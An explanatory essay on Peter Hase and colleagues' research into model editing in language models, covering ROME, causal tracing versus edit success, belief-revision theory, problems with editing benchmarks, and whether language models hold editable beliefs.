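# Hase and colleagues on the conceptual problems of model editing in language models

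## How model editing works, and what Hase found about where to edit

Model editing means changing a trained language model so that it gives a new output for a chosen fact, usually by altering its weights (the numbers set by training). Facts go out of date, models get some of them wrong, and retraining a large model to correct one fact costs far too much. Editing is meant to correct that fact without changing anything else. The field is young, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on it from 2023 alone.

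Peter Hase, a researcher in natural language processing, and his co-authors give the example of a request to move the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle, to London. Before the edit, a model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle", and after it with "London". Making this change is no longer hard, but they ask what else the model should now believe. Is the tower in Britain? Was it moved from Seattle, or was it never there? They argue that nobody has settled what the right answers would be, because model editing inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The argument is easier to follow with some knowledge of how an edit works and of an odd result Hase had published the year before about which part of a network to edit.

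Papers on editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit request keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. In practice, the request is a prompt and the string that should follow it.

Researchers then check three things. The model should give the new answer, London, after the original prompt. It should also do so after a paraphrase, such as "The Space Needle is situated in". Its answers about similar subjects should stay the same, so it should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Most later work runs these checks on CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false answer that the model initially scores well below the true one.

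Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, put the three tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rewrite score, which covers the prompt itself, is

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the new answer. An edit that lifts "London" from 0.01 to 0.90 scores about 0.90, and only certainty scores 1. All three tests look either at the edited fact in some wording or at facts that ought to stay put. A fact that ought to change along with the edit, such as the country the tower stands in, appears in none of them.

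### ROME

The main editing method here is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from the same 2022 paper as CounterFact. It rewrites one fact by changing one matrix.

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream.

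Each MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The input is a key that represents the subject, and the output is a value that encodes what the model has memorised about that subject. If this view is right, editing a fact means changing W so that the old key returns a new value.

To find the key k for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on 50 short texts, each a random opening of two to ten tokens followed by the tower's name. It then averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.

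To find the value v, ROME freezes the model's weights, substitutes a trial vector for the MLP's output at that token, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts "London" after the prompt. A penalty term keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

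W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the edit shifts the output by (v − Wk) times kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, which is small when q has little in common with k. This is why editing a fact about the Space Needle leaves facts about the Eiffel Tower mostly unchanged. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added term is one column times one row. Among all matrices that map k to v, W′ disturbs the stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

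The formula can fail when its denominator takes an abnormal value. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit a model so that it placed China in Antarctica, with a prompt that began with the single token "China". The denominator fell far outside its normal range, the update became far too large, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose fifty-fold. Later versions of ROME fix this fault.

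The method mostly works, though. On GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found that editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the right answer was still the more probable one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer also made the new answer more probable every time, but it lowered the figure for neighbouring subjects to 40.4%.

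These figures don't show how hard it can be to say what counts as a correct answer after an edit. In one sample, after an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Hase and colleagues count this as good generalisation, but warn in the same paper that an edited model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. Both descriptions fit this output, and it is hard to say whether Curie would have worked with Lister if his field had been medicine.

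### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

To choose the layer that ROME edits, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a method that estimates which layers carry a fact. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a high probability, 0.923 in an example from Hase and colleagues. In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The tracing effect of that state is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". In practice, researchers usually restore a window of several neighbouring layers, since a single MLP contributes little.

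Across 1,000+ facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, and attention accounted for little. This result led to the advice to edit an MLP in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. Layer 6 became the default for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers.

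This advice about where to edit was based on averages. Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at many layers and found that average edit quality peaked in roughly the same region as average tracing effects. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well, and did not claim that each fact has its own layer. Still, many people took "locate, then edit" to mean that the location matters, which is the natural reading.

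### Tracing effect against edit success, fact by fact

Hase did not set out to test that reading. He told Daniel Filan, in the podcast episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), that his group had replicated the tracing results and noticed that about a fifth of facts seemed to be stored in later layers. Editing those facts in the later layers looked like an easy way to raise the scores, but the scores did not go up, and early layers remained the better place to edit.

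So Hase and colleagues compared the two measurements fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they computed the tracing effect at several layers, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited the fact at the same layers with ROME and recorded the rewrite score. If editing works best where a fact is stored, rewrite scores should be higher where tracing effects are larger.

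The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

These figures need careful reading because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Most of the variance that layer explains is probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. At layer 6, where the average was 99%, there was little variation left to predict. The other scores are more informative because they left much more variance for tracing to explain, and it explained very little. For paraphrases, layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. For the average of all three scores, layer explained 62.0% and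 tracing added 0.9. The result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a different way of locating facts (setting states to zero instead of restoring them), and among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Perhaps injecting a falsehood is simply the wrong task to compare with tracing. The authors tried four altered versions:

- lowering the probability of the true answer, to erase the fact;
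- raising it, to strengthen the fact;
- training the model towards whatever it had answered when the subject was noisy;
- making the model give the true answer while the noise was still on the subject, which they call Fact Forcing.

Fact Forcing has the same input and goal as causal tracing, but it has no practical use. Tracing gave its largest gain on this task, adding 3.2 points to the explained variance when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five adjacent layers. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

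Hase and colleagues offer a guess about why an edit can succeed at a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and a strong enough write at one layer may override what five or ten other layers have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar. Hase told Filan that this picture is speculative and that one finding is hard to reconcile with it. Swapping two adjacent layers in BERT, an older language model, lowers accuracy by two or three points, while swapping the first and last lowers it by about thirty. If layers depend that much on what reaches them, it is strange that new information can enter at layer 5 or layer 15 with the same effect.

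A small observation from Benz and colleagues fits the override idea. In unedited GPT-2 XL, South Africa does not appear among the ten most likely next tokens for Elon Musk's birthplace until layer 39. After a ROME edit to "Germany" at layer 17, the new answer is already the most likely token by layer 24. This is one fact in one model, but the edited model does not appear to be using the old recall process with a new entry.

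In the 2023 paper, Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing concerns where a representation carries a fact as the model runs, while editing concerns where to intervene to change the output, so a lack of correlation between them does not make tracing wrong. Tracing helped to single out the last subject token, which is where ROME works best. Filan suggested a harsher reading, that the result may disprove the assumption that a piece of knowledge resides in one place in the network. Hase largely agreed, and said that 10 to 20% of the people he had talked to were not surprised by the result at all.

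Later work mostly supports Hase. Benz and colleagues traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. They traced the Eiffel Tower's to layer 12, 16 or 20. They tried only a handful of prompts, but a method whose result shifts by eight layers when the sentence changes is a poor guide to a single layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing, as one would expect if the layer matters and the individual fact hardly does. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers overlap with the traced region but don't match it, so they chose theirs by trying them out. *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to pick a block of layers for each model, which is defensible as a way to find the approximate range of layers, averaged over many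 facts. *LACUNA* (2026) raises a deeper problem with this whole line of research, which is that no one has independent knowledge of which parameters hold a given fact. Its remedy is to fix where the information will be stored before the model sees the data.

A successful edit at some location also doesn't show, by itself, that the behaviour is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had identified 16 heads as the location of truthfulness, and that method's own edits worked clearly better on those heads than on random ones. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads. Editing the chosen 16 now worked about as well as training the full model to be truthful, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well.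 When they edited single heads drawn at random, five of 24 matched the fully trained model. The result may not carry over to ROME, which edits individual facts rather than a broad disposition like truthfulness.

### From editing to belief revision

A successful edit reveals little about what was in the network before, which raises the question of what it reveals about the model's beliefs afterwards. Philosophers have a well-developed vocabulary for discussing that question.

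The classical theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats belief as all or nothing. An agent holds a set of sentences, sees all their logical consequences, and has to keep the set consistent. The agent adds new information to the set, but if that information conflicts with the set, the agent has to give something up, preferably whatever has the least explanatory value. Philosophers have never agreed on a rule for choosing what to give up.

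The Bayesian account replaces all-or-nothing belief with credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The agent starts with a prior, its credence before the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, its credence once it has taken the evidence E for a hypothesis H into account:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the Space Needle having moved to London. It then reads a report of the move. Such a report would appear half the time if the move had happened and once in a thousand times if it hadn't. The agent's posterior probability for the move should be about one third. AGM can't express this degree of belief. In the 2024 paper, Hase and colleagues take the Bayesian account as their standard, though they grant that it leaves hard cases open.

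Hase and colleagues trace the comparison between model editing and belief revision to earlier editing papers, including the ROME paper. Those papers held that a model should stay logically consistent when it learns something new. Hase had made the link himself in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), written with Kozareva and colleagues. That paper uses the word "belief" because knowledge, on the traditional definition, must also be true and justified. It added two tests to the usual ones, one for entailed statements and one for neutral statements about the same subject. If an edit teaches a model that a viper is a vertebrate, "A viper has a brain" is entailed and should change to match, while "A viper is venomous" is neutral and should stay the same.

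The entailed facts were a real improvement, since they check whether an edit spreads to where it should. The neutral facts turned out to be less simple, because very few facts about a subject are strictly neutral once belief comes in degrees. By 2024 Hase was using almost the same pair as an example of facts that do bear on each other. Learning that an unfamiliar animal has a backbone should change how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, though it is hard to say by how much.

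At layer 6 of GPT-J, ROME scored 99% on its own target, the probability of the new answer after the edited prompt. A model gets a perfect score on that measure only if it is certain of the new answer, so the agent who reasoned its way to a probability of one third would fail. The 2024 paper sets out twelve problems with the task, then compares an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner to test whether a score like ROME's is evidence that a model has revised a belief.

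## What an edited model should believe, and why that is hard to test

Hase and colleagues sort their twelve problems into three groups. Five concern how to define the task, three concern benchmarks, and four concern whether language models have beliefs that anyone could edit. The first eight presuppose that models have such beliefs. Any rational agent would face some of these eight, while others come from carelessly built datasets and would go away with better ones.

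### Background beliefs (problem 1)

Problem 1 starts from the raven paradox, a puzzle the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so seeing one should slightly support the claim that all ravens are black, even though it seems odd to learn about ravens by looking at apples.

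On the Bayesian account, the apple is evidence that all ravens are black, and its weight depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. Suppose, for illustration, that every raven seen so far was black and that each unseen object independently has a 1% chance of being a non-black raven. With one unseen object, the credence that all ravens are black is 0.99, and it rises to 1 if that object turns out to be a green apple. With a hundred unseen objects, the credence is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, and the same apple raises it only to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.370.

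Two agents with different prior beliefs can see the same apple, reason without error and still draw different conclusions. So when an edited language model gives a surprising answer, the edit may have failed, or the answer may follow sensibly from something the model already believed. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked which. They propose measuring the relevant background beliefs, either by asking the model or by reading them from its internal activations. That would work for a few beliefs that a researcher thinks of in advance, but the model's conclusions would still depend on its priors, as they do in any Bayesian reasoning.

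### Many possible worlds (problem 2)

Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. Nobody knows what probability the edited model should now give to "American" after the prompt "Obama's nationality is", so nobody knows how to label the test case. Hase and colleagues add that such cases are common, because denying almost any true fact leaves several alternatives open. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places.

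The example has a long history. W. V. Quine used the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. In a passage that the philosopher Rieger quotes, Quine wondered whether a coherent theory of such conditionals was possible. David Lewis's theory ranks possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. On this theory, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the closest worlds where A holds. The composers are a difficulty for the theory because, as *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* points out, there seems to be no good reason to call the world where both are Italian closer than the world where both are French.

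Similarity is also hard to define, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains. Lewis at first relied on our ordinary sense of how alike two worlds are. Kit Fine objected with a case in which Richard Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than one destroyed by war. Lewis replied with a ranked list of what matters. Avoiding large breaches of natural law came first, and resemblance in particular facts came last, with little or no weight. In another case, someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds right, but it holds fixed a particular fact, how the coin landed. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make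 of such cases.

An editor may not need Lewis's theory, though. The same encyclopedia entry contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which is plainly true, with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is probably false. The first sentence is about what to conclude on learning something, and the second is about how things would have gone otherwise. Hase and colleagues phrase the Obama example both ways. If the model is supposed to have learned the fact, a Bayesian can use priors instead of similarity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent gives two chances in a million to Trudeau being American and one in a million to Obama being Canadian. Once it learns that they are compatriots, its credence that Obama is American should be two thirds, ignoring other countries and dual citizens. So there is an answer, but it depends on the agent's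 priors, which makes problem 2 a case of problem 1 on this reading.

AGM, the all-or-nothing theory of belief revision, leaves the same gap. Take an agent with just two relevant beliefs, that Obama is American and that Trudeau is Canadian. The news forces it to give up at least one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM identifies the largest parts of the old belief set that the agent could consistently keep, then relies on a "selection function" to pick the best of them. The function can rank beliefs by how entrenched they are, so that the agent gives up single facts before laws of nature. But that ranking doesn't settle which belief to give up here, because both are about single facts.

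An edit request can also be ambiguous about whether the world has changed. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026), a paper on keeping documents current, cites an old distinction between revision, which means learning more about a world that has stayed the same, and update, which means registering that the world has changed. If "The Space Needle is in London" is a revision, the tower never stood in Seattle, but if it is an update, someone moved the tower and old photographs of it in Seattle are still accurate. The usual edit request fits both readings, but an editor could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence.

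### Complete corrigibility (problem 3)

A corrigible AI system is one that humans can change even when it has an incentive not to change. A model with corrigible beliefs would accept any edit to them. Hase and colleagues want to test this on the hardest cases, which they describe using Quine and Joseph Ullian's image of a web of belief. Any belief in the web can be revised, but this is easy for beliefs at the edge, such as where a tower stands, and harder for those near the centre.

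Hase and colleagues' example of a drastic edit is that the moon is made of cheese. This edit leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese, whether someone then told the public it was rock, and how a ball of cheese came to orbit the Earth. With Obama and Trudeau one can at least list the alternatives, but here nobody would know how to start the list. So nobody can write an answer key for the edits that would best show whether a method can change a core belief. Hase and colleagues offer no remedy, though they would not require a model to make sense of 2 + 2 = 5.

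Bayes' rule is little help here. If the prior credence is exactly zero, applying the rule means dividing by zero. If it is tiny, the answer depends on comparing tiny credences that nobody has had a reason to form, such as how likely it is that the moon is made of cheese and this was covered up, compared with it being made of cheese without a cover-up. But no user needs this edit. For a stress test, it may be enough to check that the new belief took hold and that the model still works, without grading what it concludes about Apollo.

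### Missing context (problem 4)

Most editing algorithms receive only the prompt and its new ending. A person who hears a claim usually also knows who is speaking, what the conversation is about and what evidence there is. Some of this context determines what the claim means, and the rest, especially the source, determines how much to believe it.

In Bayesian terms, the source of a report supplies the likelihoods. The agent who read about the tower's move could calculate a posterior only because it knew how much more probable such a report was if the move had happened than if it had not. An edit request comes without this ratio, so it doesn't determine a posterior. In their own experiment, Hase and colleagues choose the weight of each request themselves, counting it either as 1,000 observations of the new sentence or as the smallest number that would bring the sentence's probability to at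 least 0.95.

Without a source, it is also unclear whether the model should accept the claim. A developer who corrects a mistake wants the model to accept the correction. But the model should show some doubt when a user insists on a falsehood in conversation, and it should ideally resist an attacker who fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. By "resist", Hase and colleagues mean that a mechanism ruins the model when someone tampers with it, or that the model voices doubts about its own text, not that its weights can't change. Editing evaluations don't distinguish requests a model should accept from those it should reject. The goal in Problem 3 is a model that accepts every request, which conflicts with resistance unless the request makes clear who is asking.

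Philosophers have argued over the same point. AGM's Success postulate requires an agent to believe the new sentence after revising by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, since an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. Some later models of belief revision let the agent reject new information. The rewrite score assumes Success, since it rewards only acceptance. Deciding how much trust a given source deserves would take a theory of testimony, but the data format leaves out the source altogether, and that flaw is easy to fix.

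### Coherence at all cost (problem 5)

Checking the consequences of a new belief takes time and computation. A person who sees something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A language model working as an agent must also balance keeping its beliefs consistent against finishing its task. How much effort it should put into consistency depends on its goals, and any agent with limited resources has this problem.

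One practical part of the testing problem is much easier to deal with. Hase and colleagues found no editing study that compared methods using equal computation, and only one that measured running time. This mattered less while most methods needed no more than 20 to 40 steps of gradient descent. A method that uses a thousand times as much computation per edit may well give more coherent answers, but accuracy figures alone would not show that the extra computation was the reason. Hase and colleagues recommend controlling for computation when comparing methods.

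### Labels, vague claims and real errors (problems 6 to 8)

Problem 6 is the difficulty of labelling how probable one fact makes another, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Most annotators don't know enough zoology to give a figure. Experts may reasonably disagree because nobody knows what all the undiscovered animals are. People are also poor at estimating probabilities.

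Even good answers from annotators have to be combined into a single label. Suppose half the annotators say 5% and half say 60% (invented figures). The average is 32.5%, which none of them believes, and neither answer has a majority. Hase and colleagues note that such splits occur when people judge whether one sentence supports another, and that models trained on majority labels fail to learn the spread of human opinion. There is no agreed way to combine the answers, though they expect research on annotator disagreement to help. More expert annotators would also help, but only up to a point, because two zoologists with different priors can both be right to give different numbers, which is problem 1 again.

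Problem 7, vague claims, comes mostly from carelessness. In one dataset used for model editing, the statement "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" is labeled true. It is unclear whether that includes someone with $20 left at the end of the month, or someone with $1,000, and whether the money has to run out on essentials or may go on holidays. Another editing dataset, zsRE, labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. CounterFact treats "actor" as Tom Hanks's only profession, while a Google search listed thirteen. An edit that makes "producer" the likelier answer would then count as planting a falsehood, although Hanks is also a producer. Hase and colleagues think a sensible model should dispute such claims, and they want benchmark authors to choose more precise ones.

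Problem 8 is that nearly all evaluations change true answers into false ones, while users want to correct false ones. Hase's 2021 paper found that planting falsehoods is easier than correcting mistakes, so high scores on CounterFact may overstate how well these methods correct mistakes. Testing correction is difficult because it requires finding facts that a particular model gets wrong. As models improve, their remaining errors lie in areas such as graduate-level science, where labelling a fact is expensive and labelling its consequences costs even more.

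Hase and colleagues suggest testing edits with true facts from after the end of a model's training data, such as events in 2024 for a model trained on text up to 2023. They worry that these facts may not represent older ones that a model has wrong, and the distinction between revision and update supports this concern. A model that names last year's chief executive needs an update, after which it should give the new name and still believe that the previous executive once held the job. If a model has always had the wrong chemical formula, it needs a revision that removes the formula for every date. Success on recent events therefore shows that a method can handle updates, but not that it can correct long-standing errors. Researchers could also plant errors in a model and then correct them, but the results might depend on how they planted the errors.

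### Stating the consequences in the request

One reply to much of this is that the editor knows what the edit is for and so can state what should follow from it. Instead of "The Space Needle is in London", the editor could write that a British buyer took the tower apart last year and rebuilt it by the Thames, that it is now in the United Kingdom, and that its old site in Seattle is empty.

This settles problem 2 for the listed facts, because the editor has chosen which possible world the edit describes. It also settles the part of problem 4 that concerns meaning, and it lets a benchmark author avoid problem 6, since stipulated labels need no annotators. Even an edit saying that the moon is made of cheese can be tested on the consequences the editor describes. This is probably enough for everyday edits. When a company appoints a new chief executive, for example, the consequences are few, and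 an editor can look most of them up.

The reply works less well as a general answer. Nelson Goodman pointed out that even "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes oxygen, a dry match, little wind and an open-ended list of other conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. An editor's list of consequences would be open-ended too. Many consequences are also only probable, so the editor would have to assign probabilities to them, and would need a theory of belief revision to get those right. Tests that cover only the listed consequences can't show whether the model worked anything out. The list also gives the model no reason to believe the claim, so it leaves open how the model should treat the claim's source, and how much effort should go into keeping its beliefs consistent.

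Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) formalize the first part of this reply in *EVEDIT*. They call the old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit the "deduction anchor", and argue that a bare fact triple leaves it undefined. Take the edit "Paris is near Tokyo". If no old beliefs stay fixed, almost nothing follows from the edit except paraphrases of it. If the model keeps every old belief that the edit alone doesn't contradict, it still holds that Paris is in France, that Tokyo is in Japan and that the two countries are far apart. These beliefs and the edit are jointly inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent set implies every sentence.

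Their remedy is to replace the triple with a description of an event. They dropped CounterFact edits that could never happen as future events and had GPT-3.5 write an event for each of the others, along with five questions and answers. At least one question must be impossible to answer from the description, so that "I don't know" is the right answer. When they put the edit in the prompt without changing the weights, event descriptions made Llama 2 models much more certain of their answers than bare facts did.

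Liu and colleagues count this added certainty as an improvement, and it is one for someone who wants definite answers, but more certainty isn't always better. A reasoner told only that Paris is near Tokyo should become less sure which country Paris is in. Liu and colleagues also found that bare edits lower a model's certainty, apparently more so in models that reason better, and this drop may partly reflect sensible doubt. The undecidable questions are a real advance on earlier benchmarks, but they treat "I don't know" as the answer for everything between nearly certain and nearly ruled out, whereas the venomous vertebrate example calls for a specific probability.

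### Edits that come with reasons, causes or sources

Recent editing work supplies more context than a triple. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) pair each new fact with a short story about how it came about and how it connects to the model's existing knowledge. The model then writes its own practice questions. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's, one question is what the slogan of Sterling's company is. One copy of the model answers the questions with access to the story, and a second copy learns to give the same answers, mostly without it.

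They also built a dataset, FictBio, that partly addresses problem 8. They object that random substitutions produce absurd edits, so FictBio uses ordinary changes of officials, chief executives and headquarters. The new office-holders are fictional, so the model has no earlier associations with them. The updates are plausible but still false, and none corrects a mistake.

It is hard to tell how much the stories themselves contribute, because the full method also changes the practice questions and how the model learns from them. When Qwen3-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, the full method scored 93.8% on FictBio questions that use the new fact as a step towards another answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions, with no story, scored 86.5%. The gap was much wider on questions that combine two or three new facts, at 71.9% against 36.5%. The full method's two-copy training,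 used with only direct questions, scored 62.5% on these harder questions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, test the role of causes more directly. They forced an unedited Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to begin its answer with a false claim, then let it continue. The model went on to contradict the claim in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also contained a causal story, such as a diplomatic agreement that led to the Eiffel Tower being moved to Rome, the figure fell to 6.6%. Their editing method trains a model to reason as if it had read the story.

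Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as proof of a structural flaw in editing by overwriting. A more charitable reading is that the model was right to take the statement back, because it had seen no evidence that the tower was in Rome. The fall to 6.6% shows that a cause helps a model fit a new fact in with old ones, which bears on problem 2, but it doesn't show that the model had a good reason to believe the fact. A language model wrote the stories to order, and could write one as easily for a false claim as for a true one. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false should not change the credence given to that claim. The long world descriptions in synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true, have the same limitation.

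These methods also make problem 5 more pressing. Gao and colleagues use a second model, Gemini 3, to write the stories, then generate questions and answers and train on them, while ROME makes one change to one matrix. Comparing their accuracy is informative only if we also compare how much computation each method needs.

Neither group's method specifies how reliable the source of an edit is. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, does record sources, but in a store of claims outside the model, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each claim is tagged with its source: the model's own parameters, a retrieved document, an inference or a user. If a user disputes a stored claim, the system gives way only when its confidence in that claim is below 0.75 or a retrieved document supports the user. The evaluation scores accepting true corrections and resisting false ones separately.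 With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to claims it held and 15% of false ones. Including claims it had never stored, which it accepts from anyone, raised these figures to 87.5% and 42%. The benchmark has only 60 facts, several of the planned checks failed, and a user can still overwrite any weakly held claim without evidence.

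## Whether language models have beliefs that can be edited

The first eight problems presuppose that a language model has beliefs, that those beliefs can change, and that the change can be rational or irrational. Problems 9 to 12 concern whether these assumptions are true. If the doubts are justified, an edit that fails to spread may not mean that the editing method is bad, because the model may have had no belief to revise.

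### Whose belief an edit changes (problems 9 and 10)

A language model learns from text by many authors who disagree with one another. It can more easily predict how a text continues if it represents who is writing and what that person thinks. Jacob Andreas therefore argued in 2022 that language models are best seen as simulators of agents, and that beliefs exist "only for individual agents being modeled in context". On this view, a model that continues a flat-earther's blog and then an astronomy textbook has not contradicted itself.

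Problem 9 is that an edit request doesn't specify which simulated author's beliefs should change. The edited model might place the Space Needle in London when it writes as an encyclopedist and in Seattle when it writes as a local tour guide. Hase and colleagues suggest this may be one reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another.

Problem 10 starts from some researchers' description of language models as knowledge bases, which store information for people to look up. A database does not itself aim to be consistent. If a library catalogue lists one book on two shelves, the librarians are at fault, and nobody would call the catalogue irrational. If language models are like this, their developers are responsible for keeping them coherent after an edit.

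Hase and colleagues give the same partial answer to both problems. Developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours the kinds of output that people rate highly. This pushes a model towards one fairly truthful and consistent view of the world, but nobody knows how far. So when an edit fails, the method may be poor, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or the model may be reproducing inconsistent training text, as it was first trained to do.

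Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether one set of probabilities lies behind a model's answers. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked the answers against basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This doesn't prove that the models simulate different people in different chats, since random variation between answers could have the same effect. Still, the models were much less coherent across chats than within one, which matters for editing because an edit is supposed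 to hold in every chat.

In a 2023 paper in the Findings of EMNLP, Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad argued that people should not treat language models as editable stores of fact. Hase and colleagues reply that we still need control over individual beliefs. An outside store that the model consults would cover many everyday cases, such as a change of chief executive. But removing sensitive information from the weights is one proposed use of editing, and an outside store would not do that. A model's own beliefs can also conflict with the documents it retrieves.

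### What makes an internal state a belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper that shares four of its authors with the five-author 2024 editing paper, takes up the question of whether language models have beliefs. It treats a belief as a representation whose standard of correctness is truth. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed by, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Representing the world is not enough either. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

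By this standard, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because its internal states are correct if they help it predict the next token. It may well build an accurate picture of the world because this helps prediction, but a simpler, false picture would be better for this purpose if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model can still acquire the aim of truth through RLHF that rewards truthful answers, through a camera or other perceptual link to the world, or through training text that its developers chose for being true. They grant that RLHF may only reward what the raters take to be true.

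If Hase and colleagues are right, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models behind ROME's best-known results, have no beliefs to edit, because they learned only to predict text. This odd consequence follows from defining belief by what a state is for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a looser standard, under which we can ascribe beliefs to an animal or a robot whenever beliefs and desires together explain its behaviour well. In his interview with Hase, Filan asked why someone who just wants to understand a model should care whether its states aim at truth. Hase answered that behaviour is easier to predict from beliefs and desires when the beliefs track the truth and the desires don't distort them. Dennett's account is probably enough for most editing, since an editor mainly wants to know how the model will behave.

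Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of rational requirement. The first concerns how beliefs should change in response to evidence. They hold that it doesn't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence and because an edit is made from outside the model. The second concerns how beliefs should fit together at one time, and it applies to any model that aims at truth, regardless of how the model reached its current state.

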